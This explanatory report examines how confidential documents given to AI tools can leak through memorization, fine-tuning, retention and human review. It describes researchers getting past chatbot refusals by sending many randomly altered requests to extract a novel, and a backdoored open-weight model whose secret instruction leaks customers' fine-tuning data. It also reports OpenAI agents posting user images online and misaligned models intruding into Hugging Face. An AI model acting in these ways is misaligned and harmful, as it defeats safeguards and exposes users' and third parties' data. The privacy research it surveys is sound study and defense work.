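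p_z = p(z₁ | prompt, θ) × p(z₂ | prompt, z₁, θ) × … × p(z_T | prompt, z₁ … z_(T−1), θ)

Here T is the number of tokens, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the prompt is whatever the stranger types. If one attempt produces the passage with probability p_z, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To see the passage at least once with probability p, the stranger needs

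n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z).

For p_z = 0.0001 and p = 0.5, that is about 6,931 attempts, which is tedious for a person but easy for a program. The number rises steeply as each token becomes less likely. The table shows this for a 50-token passage (about 38 words) in which every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage | Attempts for an even chance of seeing it |
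|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | About 48,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000000000000089 | About 780 trillion |

Even a model that predicts each token correctly half the time, which is very good accuracy, would almost never reproduce a long passage in full. A model can therefore usually repeat such a passage exactly only if it has strongly memorized it.

Whether a model repeats its training data depends as much on the prompt as on the model. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens they know are in the training data, enter the first 50 and check whether the model produces the other 50. The trader does not have the first half of the letter. He could try a conventional opening, but thousands of other letters start the same way.

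Counting only exact copies can also understate the risk, because a copy with two words changed would be just as damaging. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of continuations that differ only slightly from the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B model had a probability of 0.143 of producing the exact words. Including two close variants raised this to 0.358. Some passages had no chance of being reproduced exactly but a probability above 0.85 of being reproduced with slight changes.

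The same researchers tested whether OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, would reproduce passages of Wikipedia when given the text just before them. They counted a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts on average. They found that 1.42% of passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable with small differences allowed, so counting only exact matches would miss almost half of the extractable passages. Even with the preceding text supplied, the great majority of passages were not extractable by either measure.

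### Books from commercial chatbots

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of training passages word for word from a language model, including rare and sensitive text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT. Companies train chatbots to hold a conversation, which makes them less likely to continue a text they have memorized, but Nasr's group got around this with a repetitive request unrelated to the training data. To confirm their results, they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text the model had probably trained on.

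In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get whole books out of four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the result was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book themselves.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until one succeeded. This works for the same reason as repeated extraction attempts. If each version has a small, independent chance r of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of N versions succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows.

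Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude after 258 altered requests. Gemini produced 76.8% and Grok 70.3%. GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 altered requests and then stopped after the first chapter, producing 4.0% of the book. These percentages are conservative because they count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

The results conflict with the impression that some providers give. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* tells consumers that models "do not store text like a database" and identify general patterns. This is correct about storage, since no file inside Claude contains the novel. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still output almost an entire book, and a reader worried about a confidential document cares about what the model can output.

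That is still weak evidence about an average document. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model had memorized heavily, and generally reported the best run for each combination of book and model. Even so, most of their experiments with books in copyright recovered 10% or less of the book. The models are also more than a year old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface by late November 2025.

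### Telling a memorized passage from a guess

A model can produce a convincing sentence about a takeover that nobody is planning. A trader who reads it has nothing to check it against, whereas Ahmed's team could compare the output with a printed book.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that even researchers who know the original text can mistake ordinary prediction for memorization. In the most extreme example, a researcher asks a chatbot to repeat a passage included in the prompt. The chatbot does this equally well whether or not the passage was in its training data, because it only has to copy the prompt. Someone who pastes half a contract into a chatbot and is alarmed by how well it completes the rest may be making a milder version of the same mistake.

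A cleverer method can fail in the same way. Some researchers have used a program to search for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treated success as evidence that the model had memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got the same model, Llama 2 13B, to output a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, which the model could not have memorized because its training had ended long before.

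Their solution is to run the same test on comparable text that the model can't have seen. They give each passage a score, usually the probability that the model produces it, and calculate

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of unseen passages. If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the suspect one, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, and ordinary prediction becomes an unlikely explanation.

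They applied this to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Without this comparison, many lucky guesses would have looked like memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

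The trader would have serious difficulty telling whether the model had memorized the merger letter or guessed its contents. The valuable part of the letter, that one company will offer a certain price for another, takes perhaps a dozen tokens, and correct guesses are hardest to distinguish from memorized text at about that length. He could ask the same question about similar companies and see whether the model gives equally definite answers. If it predicts a bid for all of them, its answer about the real target is useless to him. A longer extract would be more convincing, but the model is much less likely to produce one.

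The comparison can also detect memorization that nobody could exploit. The same team examined four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, comparing each with a newer book by the same author. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the memorized passages were so unlikely to come out that extracting them at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

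Text can therefore leave a detectable trace in a model even if no user could realistically extract it. In the copyright case *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, although the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it. A court deciding whether a client has lost confidentiality would instead ask whether the information has reached anyone.

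### From a famous book to a private letter

*Harry Potter* is close to a worst case for memorization. Copies and quotations are all over the internet, so a model may train on the same sentences many times. The solicitor's letter may appear only once in the training data, and the evidence suggests that models retain no usable copy of most text like that. One of the four books in the Llama experiment, *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorization even though the training data included it.

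A model may train on the same confidential text many times, which is a reason to be less confident. Lawyers who upload a letter usually ask for changes, perhaps a shorter version, then a more formal one, then a translation, until one conversation contains ten near-copies of the same paragraph. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that training on near-duplicates counts as training on the same content. The client, the bank and the other side's advisers may also upload their own copies. Outsiders also don't know how many times a provider trains on a given conversation.

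Results from Wikipedia and published novels don't show how often models repeat text from users' chats. The best evidence would come from a provider that planted canaries in realistic conversations, some once and some in several drafts, and published the exposure of each. Without such figures, it is reasonable to call the risk for a single letter low, but not to give a numerical estimate.

Time reduces the risk further in this case, because the merger is secret only until it is announced, and a model released afterwards can't help the trader. But the model could be released before the announcement, since a provider can turn user sessions into a new model within hours, as Cursor has done with its coding assistant. A trade secret or a medical history stays sensitive no matter when the model is released.

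### The images that left OpenAI's training systems

None of these extraction studies documents a chatbot repeating one user's conversation to another because it had trained on that conversation. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because the person whose text leaked would seldom find out, and the person who received it might assume the chatbot had made it up.

In one documented case, however, user data left a training system without anyone extracting it from a model's parameters. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that can take actions such as visiting websites, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, at links that were not publicly listed. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the agents sent the data out of OpenAI's internal training and testing systems.

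OpenAI called the posting of the images "not an appropriate use of this data" and has worked with the hosting companies to remove most of them. The most serious incident in the same review was an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's published findings, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attribute the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

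The case makes the training setting more important, because it shows that a file in a training system can leak even if no model ever memorizes it. The formula at the start of this section doesn't cover that route. All 53 images came from accounts that allowed training, so either the ordinary business default or an opt-out on a free account would have kept such images out of the training system.

OpenAI had filtered out account details before training and said it could not link the images back to user accounts. This protects users' identities, but it also prevents the company from telling a solicitor that her document was among those posted. Constantin notes that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's practices who spoke to Reuters, anonymized data may still contain personal details.

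### The merger letter with training on and off

In setup A, the free chatbot on default settings, OpenAI may train on the letter, and the filter would probably not remove the commercial terms. A model is unlikely to memorize one letter well enough to reproduce it. The trader would also need a suitable prompt, many attempts and some reason to believe the result, all before the announcement. The risk is much smaller than if the letter were published, but the client gets nothing in return for taking it. The posted images also show that inputs can leak without a model memorizing them.

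She can avoid it without buying anything by starting a temporary chat before she uploads the letter. But if she saves that chat, it becomes an ordinary one and follows her account's training setting.

In setup B, the same free chatbot with training switched off, the letter normally doesn't reach a training set, so the model's size and the trader's skill make no difference. On this leak path, B protects the letter about as well as the business plan in setup C, although an organization can enforce its choice and the free user has to remember to switch training off herself. If she clicks the thumbs-up on the summary, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, including the letter, as in setup A.

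## Fine-tuning a model on an organization's own documents

Even if a provider promises not to train on a customer's inputs, the customer can still train a model on them itself. Many organizations fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as their past letters or support tickets. Most of the regulators' definitions would class the result as a closed tool, since only the organization's own staff can use it. Yet it can carry more memorization risk than a public chatbot, because the dataset is small, training passes over it several times, and the users include colleagues who know what to ask.

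### Why a small private dataset leaves a stronger trace

If a provider trains on the merger letter among a billion other texts, the letter accounts for a tiny share of the corrections to the model. In a set of 3,000 documents, it accounts for about one 3,000th of the corrections on every pass. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. In the medical test, they attached a made-up patient number to each case, then later gave the tuned model only the number and asked for the diagnosis, so it could answer only from memory. Across their tests, models memorized more when the dataset was smaller, the training steps were larger or training went on longer.

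Engineers usually stop training when the model no longer improves on documents held out of training. This removed much of the memorization, but it protected rare details least. In one experiment, the answer in 20 of 2,000 training examples was a job applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the application and was as unpredictable as an offer price. Training continued because the model kept improving on the other 1,980 examples. Each extra pass repeated the 20 numbers, and the model memorized them almost perfectly with no sign of a problem in its overall error.

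### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper and very common method, freezes each original matrix W₀ and adds a correction made from two thin ones:

W = W₀ + αBA

The matrix W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, α is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while training a rank-8 adapter adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. The organization can keep the adapter as a separate small file.

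LoRA's low rank forces the adapter to compress what it learns, which favors patterns that many documents share over the details of one. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) had each tuned model write 1,000 passages from an empty prompt and ran a plagiarism detector on them. When every training text appeared 20 times, the rate of paraphrased training text rose above 50% with full tuning of the small model GPT-2 but stayed close to zero with LoRA.

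But even a small adapter can memorize a short confidential text. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, used LoRA to tune Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects, in three passes. In one trial, a report appeared 16 times and the adapter had a rank of 1. This gave the adapter 262,144 adjustable numbers, fewer than one for every 25,000 in the model. Given the first half of the report, the model completed the rest word for word.

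Savine also tested whether someone could tell which reports the model had trained on, by comparing the probabilities that the tuned and untuned models gave each report. Given one report from the training set and one unseen report, this method identified the training report 68% to 83% of the time, depending on the adapter. The rate was highest for adapters on the "value" matrices, which carry content from one part of a text to another. Memorization increased with adapter rank up to a rank of about 50, then leveled off. The matrices that memorized the most are also among the most useful to tune.

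### What a well-informed user can recover

Wang and Li's empty prompt represents an attacker who knows nothing about the documents. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knows the text just before the secret. They trained adapters for four small models on data in which email addresses and phone numbers appeared between 1 and 50 times. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the items that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of the items that appeared up to ten times, but 61.7% of those that appeared fifty times. These rates are probably higher than ordinary office use would produce, since the training task itself was to output personal details. Because the rates differ so much between models, an organization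 cannot estimate its own risk from someone else's results.

Knowing the text on both sides of a secret helps an attacker even more with diffusion language models, which fill in blanks. Luo and colleagues found that these models leak less than left-to-right ones, but their tests supplied only the preceding text. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned two diffusion models for five passes over 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the emails and asks the model to fill the gaps.

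After tuning, one of the models, LLaDA-8B, restored 40.5% of the email addresses exactly, up from 1.4%, and 28.9% of the phone numbers, up from 0.3%. When given only the text before each address, it restored 16.3% of the addresses. Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model, restored 35.9% from the preceding text alone, and about 50% when the researchers also used the text after the gap to choose among 16 guesses. If a firm discloses redacted contracts and lets the recipients use a model trained on the originals, they could therefore recover some of the redacted details.

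Adapters were not consistently safer than full fine-tuning in these tests. When Wang and Asokan supplied the beginning and end of a passage, LLaDA with an adapter reproduced more passages word for word than the fully tuned version (0.72% against 0.41%), but fewer email addresses. Further training on general instructions reduced the recovery of email addresses but left phone numbers about as easy to extract as before.

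### Models built on an open-weight base

Savine's comparison works only for someone who has the untuned model, which anyone can download if the organization started from an open-weight model. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) argues that access to the untuned model makes the tuning data easier to identify, because the difference between the two models isolates what the organization's documents added.

The maker of the base model may also have tampered with it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tests an attack in which a dishonest maker trains a model, before releasing it, to repeat its training questions when given a secret instruction. The instruction still works after a customer fine-tunes the model, but the model now repeats the customer's questions because it learned them most recently. By sending ordinary requests to the fine-tuned model, the researchers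 recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 training questions word for word, and 94.9% when they knew the questions' opening words.

The attack works only if the maker can query the tuned model, so it threatens a chatbot on a company's website much more than one that only employees can reach. It also depends on a common default in tuning software, which trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Turning that off should help, but it doesn't make questions safe. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.2 1B on German hospital records in which names appeared only in the inputs. In their broadest test, the tuned model output 1,334 different names from the records, compared with 719 for the untuned model. But the tuned model almost never matched a name to the right passage, and many of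 the names are common enough to guess.

### A lawyer on the wrong side of the wall

Suppose the solicitor's firm fine-tunes one model on documents from all its matters, so that first drafts follow the house style. By then, the merger has produced 40 documents, including drafts of the letter, emails and a board paper. In three passes over these documents, the model trains on the names of the bidder and the target together 120 times.

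A lawyer in another team acts for one of the target's suppliers. The firm has walled him off from the merger, and he cannot open its folder in the file system. He asks the model to draft a letter to the target about renewing the supply contract. The draft includes a clause about a change of ownership and names the bidder, because one company's name so often followed the other's in the training data. This is the leak between clients that the American Bar Association's committee feared, and it happened without an attack, in a system that no outsider can use.

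He might think the model made up the clause. But he can check this much more easily than the trader with a public chatbot, because he has the firm's templates and can give the model the opening of a merger letter almost word for word.

No published experiment covers this situation, and most of the research uses models far smaller than a firm would probably choose. The firm could measure its own risk by planting canaries, in this case invented deals, in the training documents.

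### Why access rights do not survive training

A file system protects the letter by attaching a list of permitted readers to it and checking the list whenever someone tries to open it. Training combines the documents into one set of parameters. In simplified form,

θ(tuned) = θ(base) − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ),

where gᵢ is the correction from document i and η the step size. The sum keeps no record of which part came from the merger letter, and the model uses the same parameters to answer everyone. When the walled-off lawyer asks his question, the software has no separate item to withhold. A filter on the answers can catch patterns such as account numbers, but it cannot tell whether a sentence about the target derives from a file he may not read.

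In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft write that tuning on several departments' data "flattens internal data silos". They stress that restricted facts can also come out in paraphrase. Their remedy is a strict rule that a person may use a tuned model only if he or she may open every document in its training set. If Aᵢ is the set of people who may open document i, the permitted users are

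A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

the people who appear in all the sets. For a model tuned on all of a law firm's matters, that is probably nobody.

The firm therefore has to choose between training on more documents and giving more people access to the model. Microsoft has built the rule into Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data. If an administrator names a group of users, the software can simply take the documents that all of them may open. Without a named group, it has to find a large set of people and documents in which every person may open every document. Finding the largest such set is computationally very hard, so Bhatt and colleagues start from the existing access lists. Permissions can also change after training. If the firm later bars a lawyer from the merger documents, it must take the model away from him or retrain it without those documents.

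### Separate adapters and fewer copies

The firm could instead train one adapter per matter on a shared, frozen base. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that uses the user's key to select one adapter for each request. The walled-off lawyer's questions would never reach the parameters that the merger documents changed. The merger adapter might still memorize the letter, but only the merger team could use that adapter.

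With a separate adapter for each matter, the firm has to train, store and update a large number of them. Each adapter also learns from only one matter, so the firm loses the experience across deals that made tuning attractive. Lawyers who work on several matters need several adapters at once, and *PermDoRA* (2026) examines how adapters interfere with one another when a system merges them. Dividing a single model's parameters by permission looks even less promising. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separating restricted knowledge cleanly from general ability is nearly impossible without degrading the model.

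Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, requires few resources, and Noor and colleagues' results suggest that it can greatly reduce how much training data a model reproduces. When they trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 items at different frequencies, it reproduced none of those that appeared once and 90% of those that appeared ten times. But deduplication software looks for repeated wording, so it may miss the merger price if 40 documents each phrase it differently. And in the hospital records, repetition accounted for less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced a name, perhaps because it did not need the names for its task.

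### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. With ε at zero, the letter could not affect the model. As ε grows, someone who studies the model can learn more about whether the letter was in the data. Suppose the walled-off lawyer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that it was. Ignoring δ, the guarantee caps his belief after he studies the model as follows.

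| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |

To achieve this, the training program calculates each record's correction separately, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the parameters. Noor and colleagues found that shrinking alone delayed extraction from Llama 3.2 1B, but the model still reproduced every item that had appeared 50 times. With both shrinking and noise, at ε = 5, they extracted nothing from any of the four models in 9,600 attempts.

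Real attacks achieve much less than a guarantee of ε = 5 or 8 would allow. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which Enron emails a LoRA adapter had been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their attack scored 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.73 at ε = 8 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1. They also found that the same ε tends to protect less when the private data resembles the base model's original training data, as ordinary business email may.

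The noise makes the model less accurate. In Noor and colleagues' tests at ε = 5, Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, where guessing would give about 33%. Gemma 2 2B's fell less, from 86.5% to 73.8%. Some of this loss may be avoidable, because the researchers kept the other training settings the same for comparison, and private training often needs larger batches and more passes through the data.

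The more serious weakness for a law firm is that the standard guarantee covers only one record, and a secret may appear in many. If 40 documents reveal the merger, the effective ε for the secret is up to 40 times as large. Even a very strict ε of 0.1 can become as high as 4, which would let the lawyer's belief rise from 1% to about 36%. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting groups of related documents in this way would make the model perform too poorly to be usable.

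Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a penalty that reduces accuracy less. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and penalize the main model wherever it becomes much more confident than the reference. This brought memorization close to that of an untrained model and lowered accuracy only slightly, but it carries no formal guarantee. It also assumes that each secret is in only one half, so the firm would have to keep all 40 merger documents in the same half.

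### Leaving the documents outside the model

The firm can also keep its documents in a searchable store and let the model read the relevant ones when someone asks a question. The software can then check the user's permissions each time, and deleting a file removes it without any retraining. Bhatt and colleagues point out that tuning teaches a model a specialist field more effectively, and makes each answer cheaper because the input can be shorter. But the solicitor's firm wants a model that writes like its lawyers, which doesn't require the model to recall an offer price. The firm could tune the model on templates that everyone in the firm may open, and keep live matters in the store.

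## What providers keep, who can read it and who can demand it

A firm that keeps its documents in a searchable store, outside any model, still sends them to the AI provider whenever a lawyer asks about them. The provider usually retains a readable copy. While that copy exists, the provider's staff may read it, a court may order the provider to hand it over, and a thief may steal it. Most of the regulators' definitions depend on training or on who has access to the tool, so a tool can count as closed even if its provider keeps the merger letter for years.

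### How long a conversation lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic keep most chats until someone deletes them, then remove them from their systems within 30 days. Google deletes chats automatically after a set period, as does Microsoft in its consumer app. The table gives the default terms for 2026.

| Service | Kept by default | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes it | Copies needed for security or legal reasons |
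| ChatGPT Business | Until the user deletes it | Copies the law requires |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes it, or for a period the customer sets | Copies the law requires |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days in safety logs | Files and conversations the customer stores; copies needed to prevent harm |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes it | Flagged chats, 2 years; chats sent as feedback, 5 years; training copies, 5 years |
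| Claude for Work | Until the user deletes it | Flagged chats, 2 years; chats sent as feedback, 5 years |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Flagged text, 2 years; files the customer stores |
| Gemini, personal account | 18 months | Chats that a person has reviewed, 3 years |
| Gemini app, Google Workspace | 18 months | Feedback, 18 months |
| Copilot, personal account | 18 months | None listed |

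The label "enterprise" is a poor guide to these periods. Google's personal and business versions of the Gemini app both keep chats for 18 months by default, and for only 72 hours if chat history is switched off, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its Workspace privacy page (2026). For consumers and businesses alike, Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the score its safety software gave the chat for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* (consumers) and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (businesses).

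Business products differ more in who decides how long data is kept. A Workspace administrator can set one retention period for the whole organization. OpenAI (2026) promises control over retention to its Enterprise, Edu and healthcare customers, but does not include ChatGPT Business. A small firm using setup C therefore depends on each lawyer to delete what she no longer needs.

Even on the Enterprise plan, the shortest automatic deletion period is 90 days, according to OpenAI's training material for customers. If the companies will announce the merger in six weeks, a solicitor who uploads the letter to a free account and deletes it the same afternoon normally leaves OpenAI with a copy for a month at most, while a colleague who relies on the Enterprise plan's automatic deletion leaves one there until well after the announcement. OpenAI also removes chats deleted from business workspaces within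 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them, according to its entry in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service.

### Copies that deletion does not reach

Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Before sending a chat to an outside reviewer, Google disconnects it from the user's account. This hides her identity, but it also means that deleting her history doesn't delete the reviewed copy. Disconnecting the chat does little to protect the merger letter, because the secret is in the text itself.

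The solicitor can stop Google from using future chats to improve its models by turning off the Keep Activity setting. Human reviewers may still help check those chats for abuse. Sending feedback also undoes much of the opt-out. If she reports a bad answer, Google may collect the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files, and keep reviewed material for up to three years. So if she complains about a restaurant recommendation in the evening, a reviewer could see the letter she uploaded that morning.

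Anthropic's consumer terms make a decision to allow training easier to reverse in one respect. If a user allows training, the company may keep a de-identified copy of a chat in its training systems for up to five years. If she later deletes the chat or turns the setting off, Anthropic will not use that chat in future training, but it can't remove it from a training run that has already started.

### How a conversation reaches a human reader

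Human review, in which a provider's employees or contractors read inputs, usually starts with a program called a classifier. It scores each conversation for signs of abuse, such as fraud or an attempt to write malware, and flags those that score above a threshold. A person may then read a flagged conversation to decide whether the classifier was right.

The subject of the work therefore affects the risk. A merger letter would rarely trigger a classifier because it looks like ordinary business correspondence. A defense lawyer's summary of how her client allegedly laundered money is more likely to trigger one, although her purpose is legitimate and her duty of confidentiality is at least as strong.

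Providers also select ordinary conversations for review to check how well their models answer. Google's reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and write a better one, which Google uses to improve later models. Providers don't have to suspect wrongdoing to select a conversation for this kind of review, so even an innocuous letter can be selected.

Support is another route, because a user who reports a fault may have to show the provider the conversation in which it happened.

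| Service | When a person may read the text | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | To investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or improve models | People OpenAI has authorized |
| Claude, personal account | To enforce usage rules, handle feedback or, if the user allows training, improve models | Small groups of Anthropic staff |
| Gemini, personal account | To judge and improve answers, handle feedback or check for abuse | Reviewers who include contractors |
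| Gemini, Google Workspace | If the customer gives permission | Google's reviewers |
| Copilot, personal account | To improve the product or check suspected violations | Trained reviewers and outside research organizations |
| Models on Microsoft's Azure | After software flags the text or a pattern of use | Microsoft employees |

The public or enterprise label is a better guide to whether staff can read inputs than to what the provider stores. Google reviews a subset of personal chats by default, but promises not to do so for Workspace customers without permission. Anthropic tells consumers that employees can't open their conversations by default, with exceptions for feedback and rule enforcement. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* adds that a few people who work on model training may see chats from users who allow it. It also advises users to be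 careful about sharing confidential business documents.

Microsoft's terms for its consumer Copilot are the broadest of the six. Microsoft lets outside research organizations examine conversation logs, for example to study how people search for extremist content, and offers no way to opt out of human review. These terms cover versions of the app released before August 18, 2026. Microsoft has a separate privacy page for the version it released that day.

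How often people read chats is harder to establish, because providers generally don't publish the rate. But even a small chance adds up over many conversations, as it does over repeated attempts at extraction. If reviewers read one conversation in 10,000, a solicitor who had 500 conversations in a year would have about a 5% chance of having at least one read. A firm whose lawyers had 100,000 conversations between them could be almost certain that someone outside the firm had read at least one.

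In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors hired to review conversations with Meta's AI regularly saw users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and photographs. Users had typed or uploaded much of this themselves.

A reviewer who reads the merger letter would learn the secret at once, whereas extracting it from a model takes luck and repeated attempts. Exploiting the secret would put his job at risk and probably breach a confidentiality agreement, and his employer may log what he opens. Even so, a single letter is more directly exposed by human review than by memorization.

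### Switching off human review on Microsoft's cloud

Companies that build their own AI tools often run the models on Microsoft's Azure, which may sample a customer's text when it detects signs of abuse. An AI model normally checks the sample first and does not store it. If a Microsoft employee needs to review the text, they must use a secured workstation, get a manager's approval and retrieve the text one request at a time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

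Azure keeps the text for these reviewers in a separate store. It keeps the text there for up to 30 days, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's support forum.

A customer with confidential data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which turns off both the storage and the human review. But Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible program, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. A large bank probably has an account team, but a five-person law firm that pays for Azure by credit card probably doesn't, so the firm could sign up for the same "enterprise" service and be unable to get the same protection.

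Unusually, approved customers can check whether storage for abuse monitoring is off. The ContentLogging value in Azure's account settings is "false" only when this storage is off. But software may still examine each request as it passes through. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

In documentation published under an earlier product name, Microsoft stated that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the connected assistant in setup D, had opted out of Azure's human abuse review. Under those terms, a firm that buys Copilot automatically gets an exemption that a firm building its own tool on Azure has to apply for.

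### What zero data retention leaves out

Setup E, programmatic access with zero data retention, goes further than any of these because it normally leaves OpenAI's staff with no copy to review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives one exception that no customer can negotiate away. If software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, because US law requires the company to report such material. A lawyer handling evidence in an abuse case therefore can't rely on zero data retention for flagged images.

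Other exceptions depend on how the customer's program works. Besides stored files, OpenAI keeps stored conversations, batches of requests and fine-tuning data until the customer deletes them. If a program runs a long task in the background, OpenAI saves the response for about ten minutes for the program to collect. OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

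Anthropic applies zero data retention to eligible parts of its API and to Claude Code, its programming assistant, on Enterprise plans, though it still keeps the safety scores. The ordinary Claude chat window has standard retention even for Enterprise customers, so a solicitor who types into it is not covered by the zero-retention agreement her firm's programmers use.

In June 2026, Anthropic narrowed the arrangement further. It began keeping inputs and outputs from its most capable class of models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. The change covered every platform that offers these models, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and applied even to most customers with zero-retention agreements. Those customers could keep their old terms only by using less capable models.

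The reason is that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a request until one succeeds. Ahmed and colleagues used this method to extract a novel from Claude. A system that discards each request after checking it can't recognize the pattern, because it has no record of the earlier attempts.

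By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in cases such as a safety flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. These safeguards are substantial, but Anthropic still keeps a copy, which would break a bank's promise to its clients that no AI company would store their data.

Within months, both companies offered ways to look for patterns without holding readable text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing leaves the content on computers the customer controls, or encrypts it with keys only the customer has. Automated systems examine related requests together and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the monitoring records can stay in the customer's cloud account and warnings go to the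 customer's staff instead of Anthropic's.

Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from fall 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers may use Claude Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* calls this a temporary arrangement that the company may change or withdraw. So in late 2026 a firm using setup E has to check which model, features and exemption apply, as well as its contract, to know whether the provider will keep the letter.

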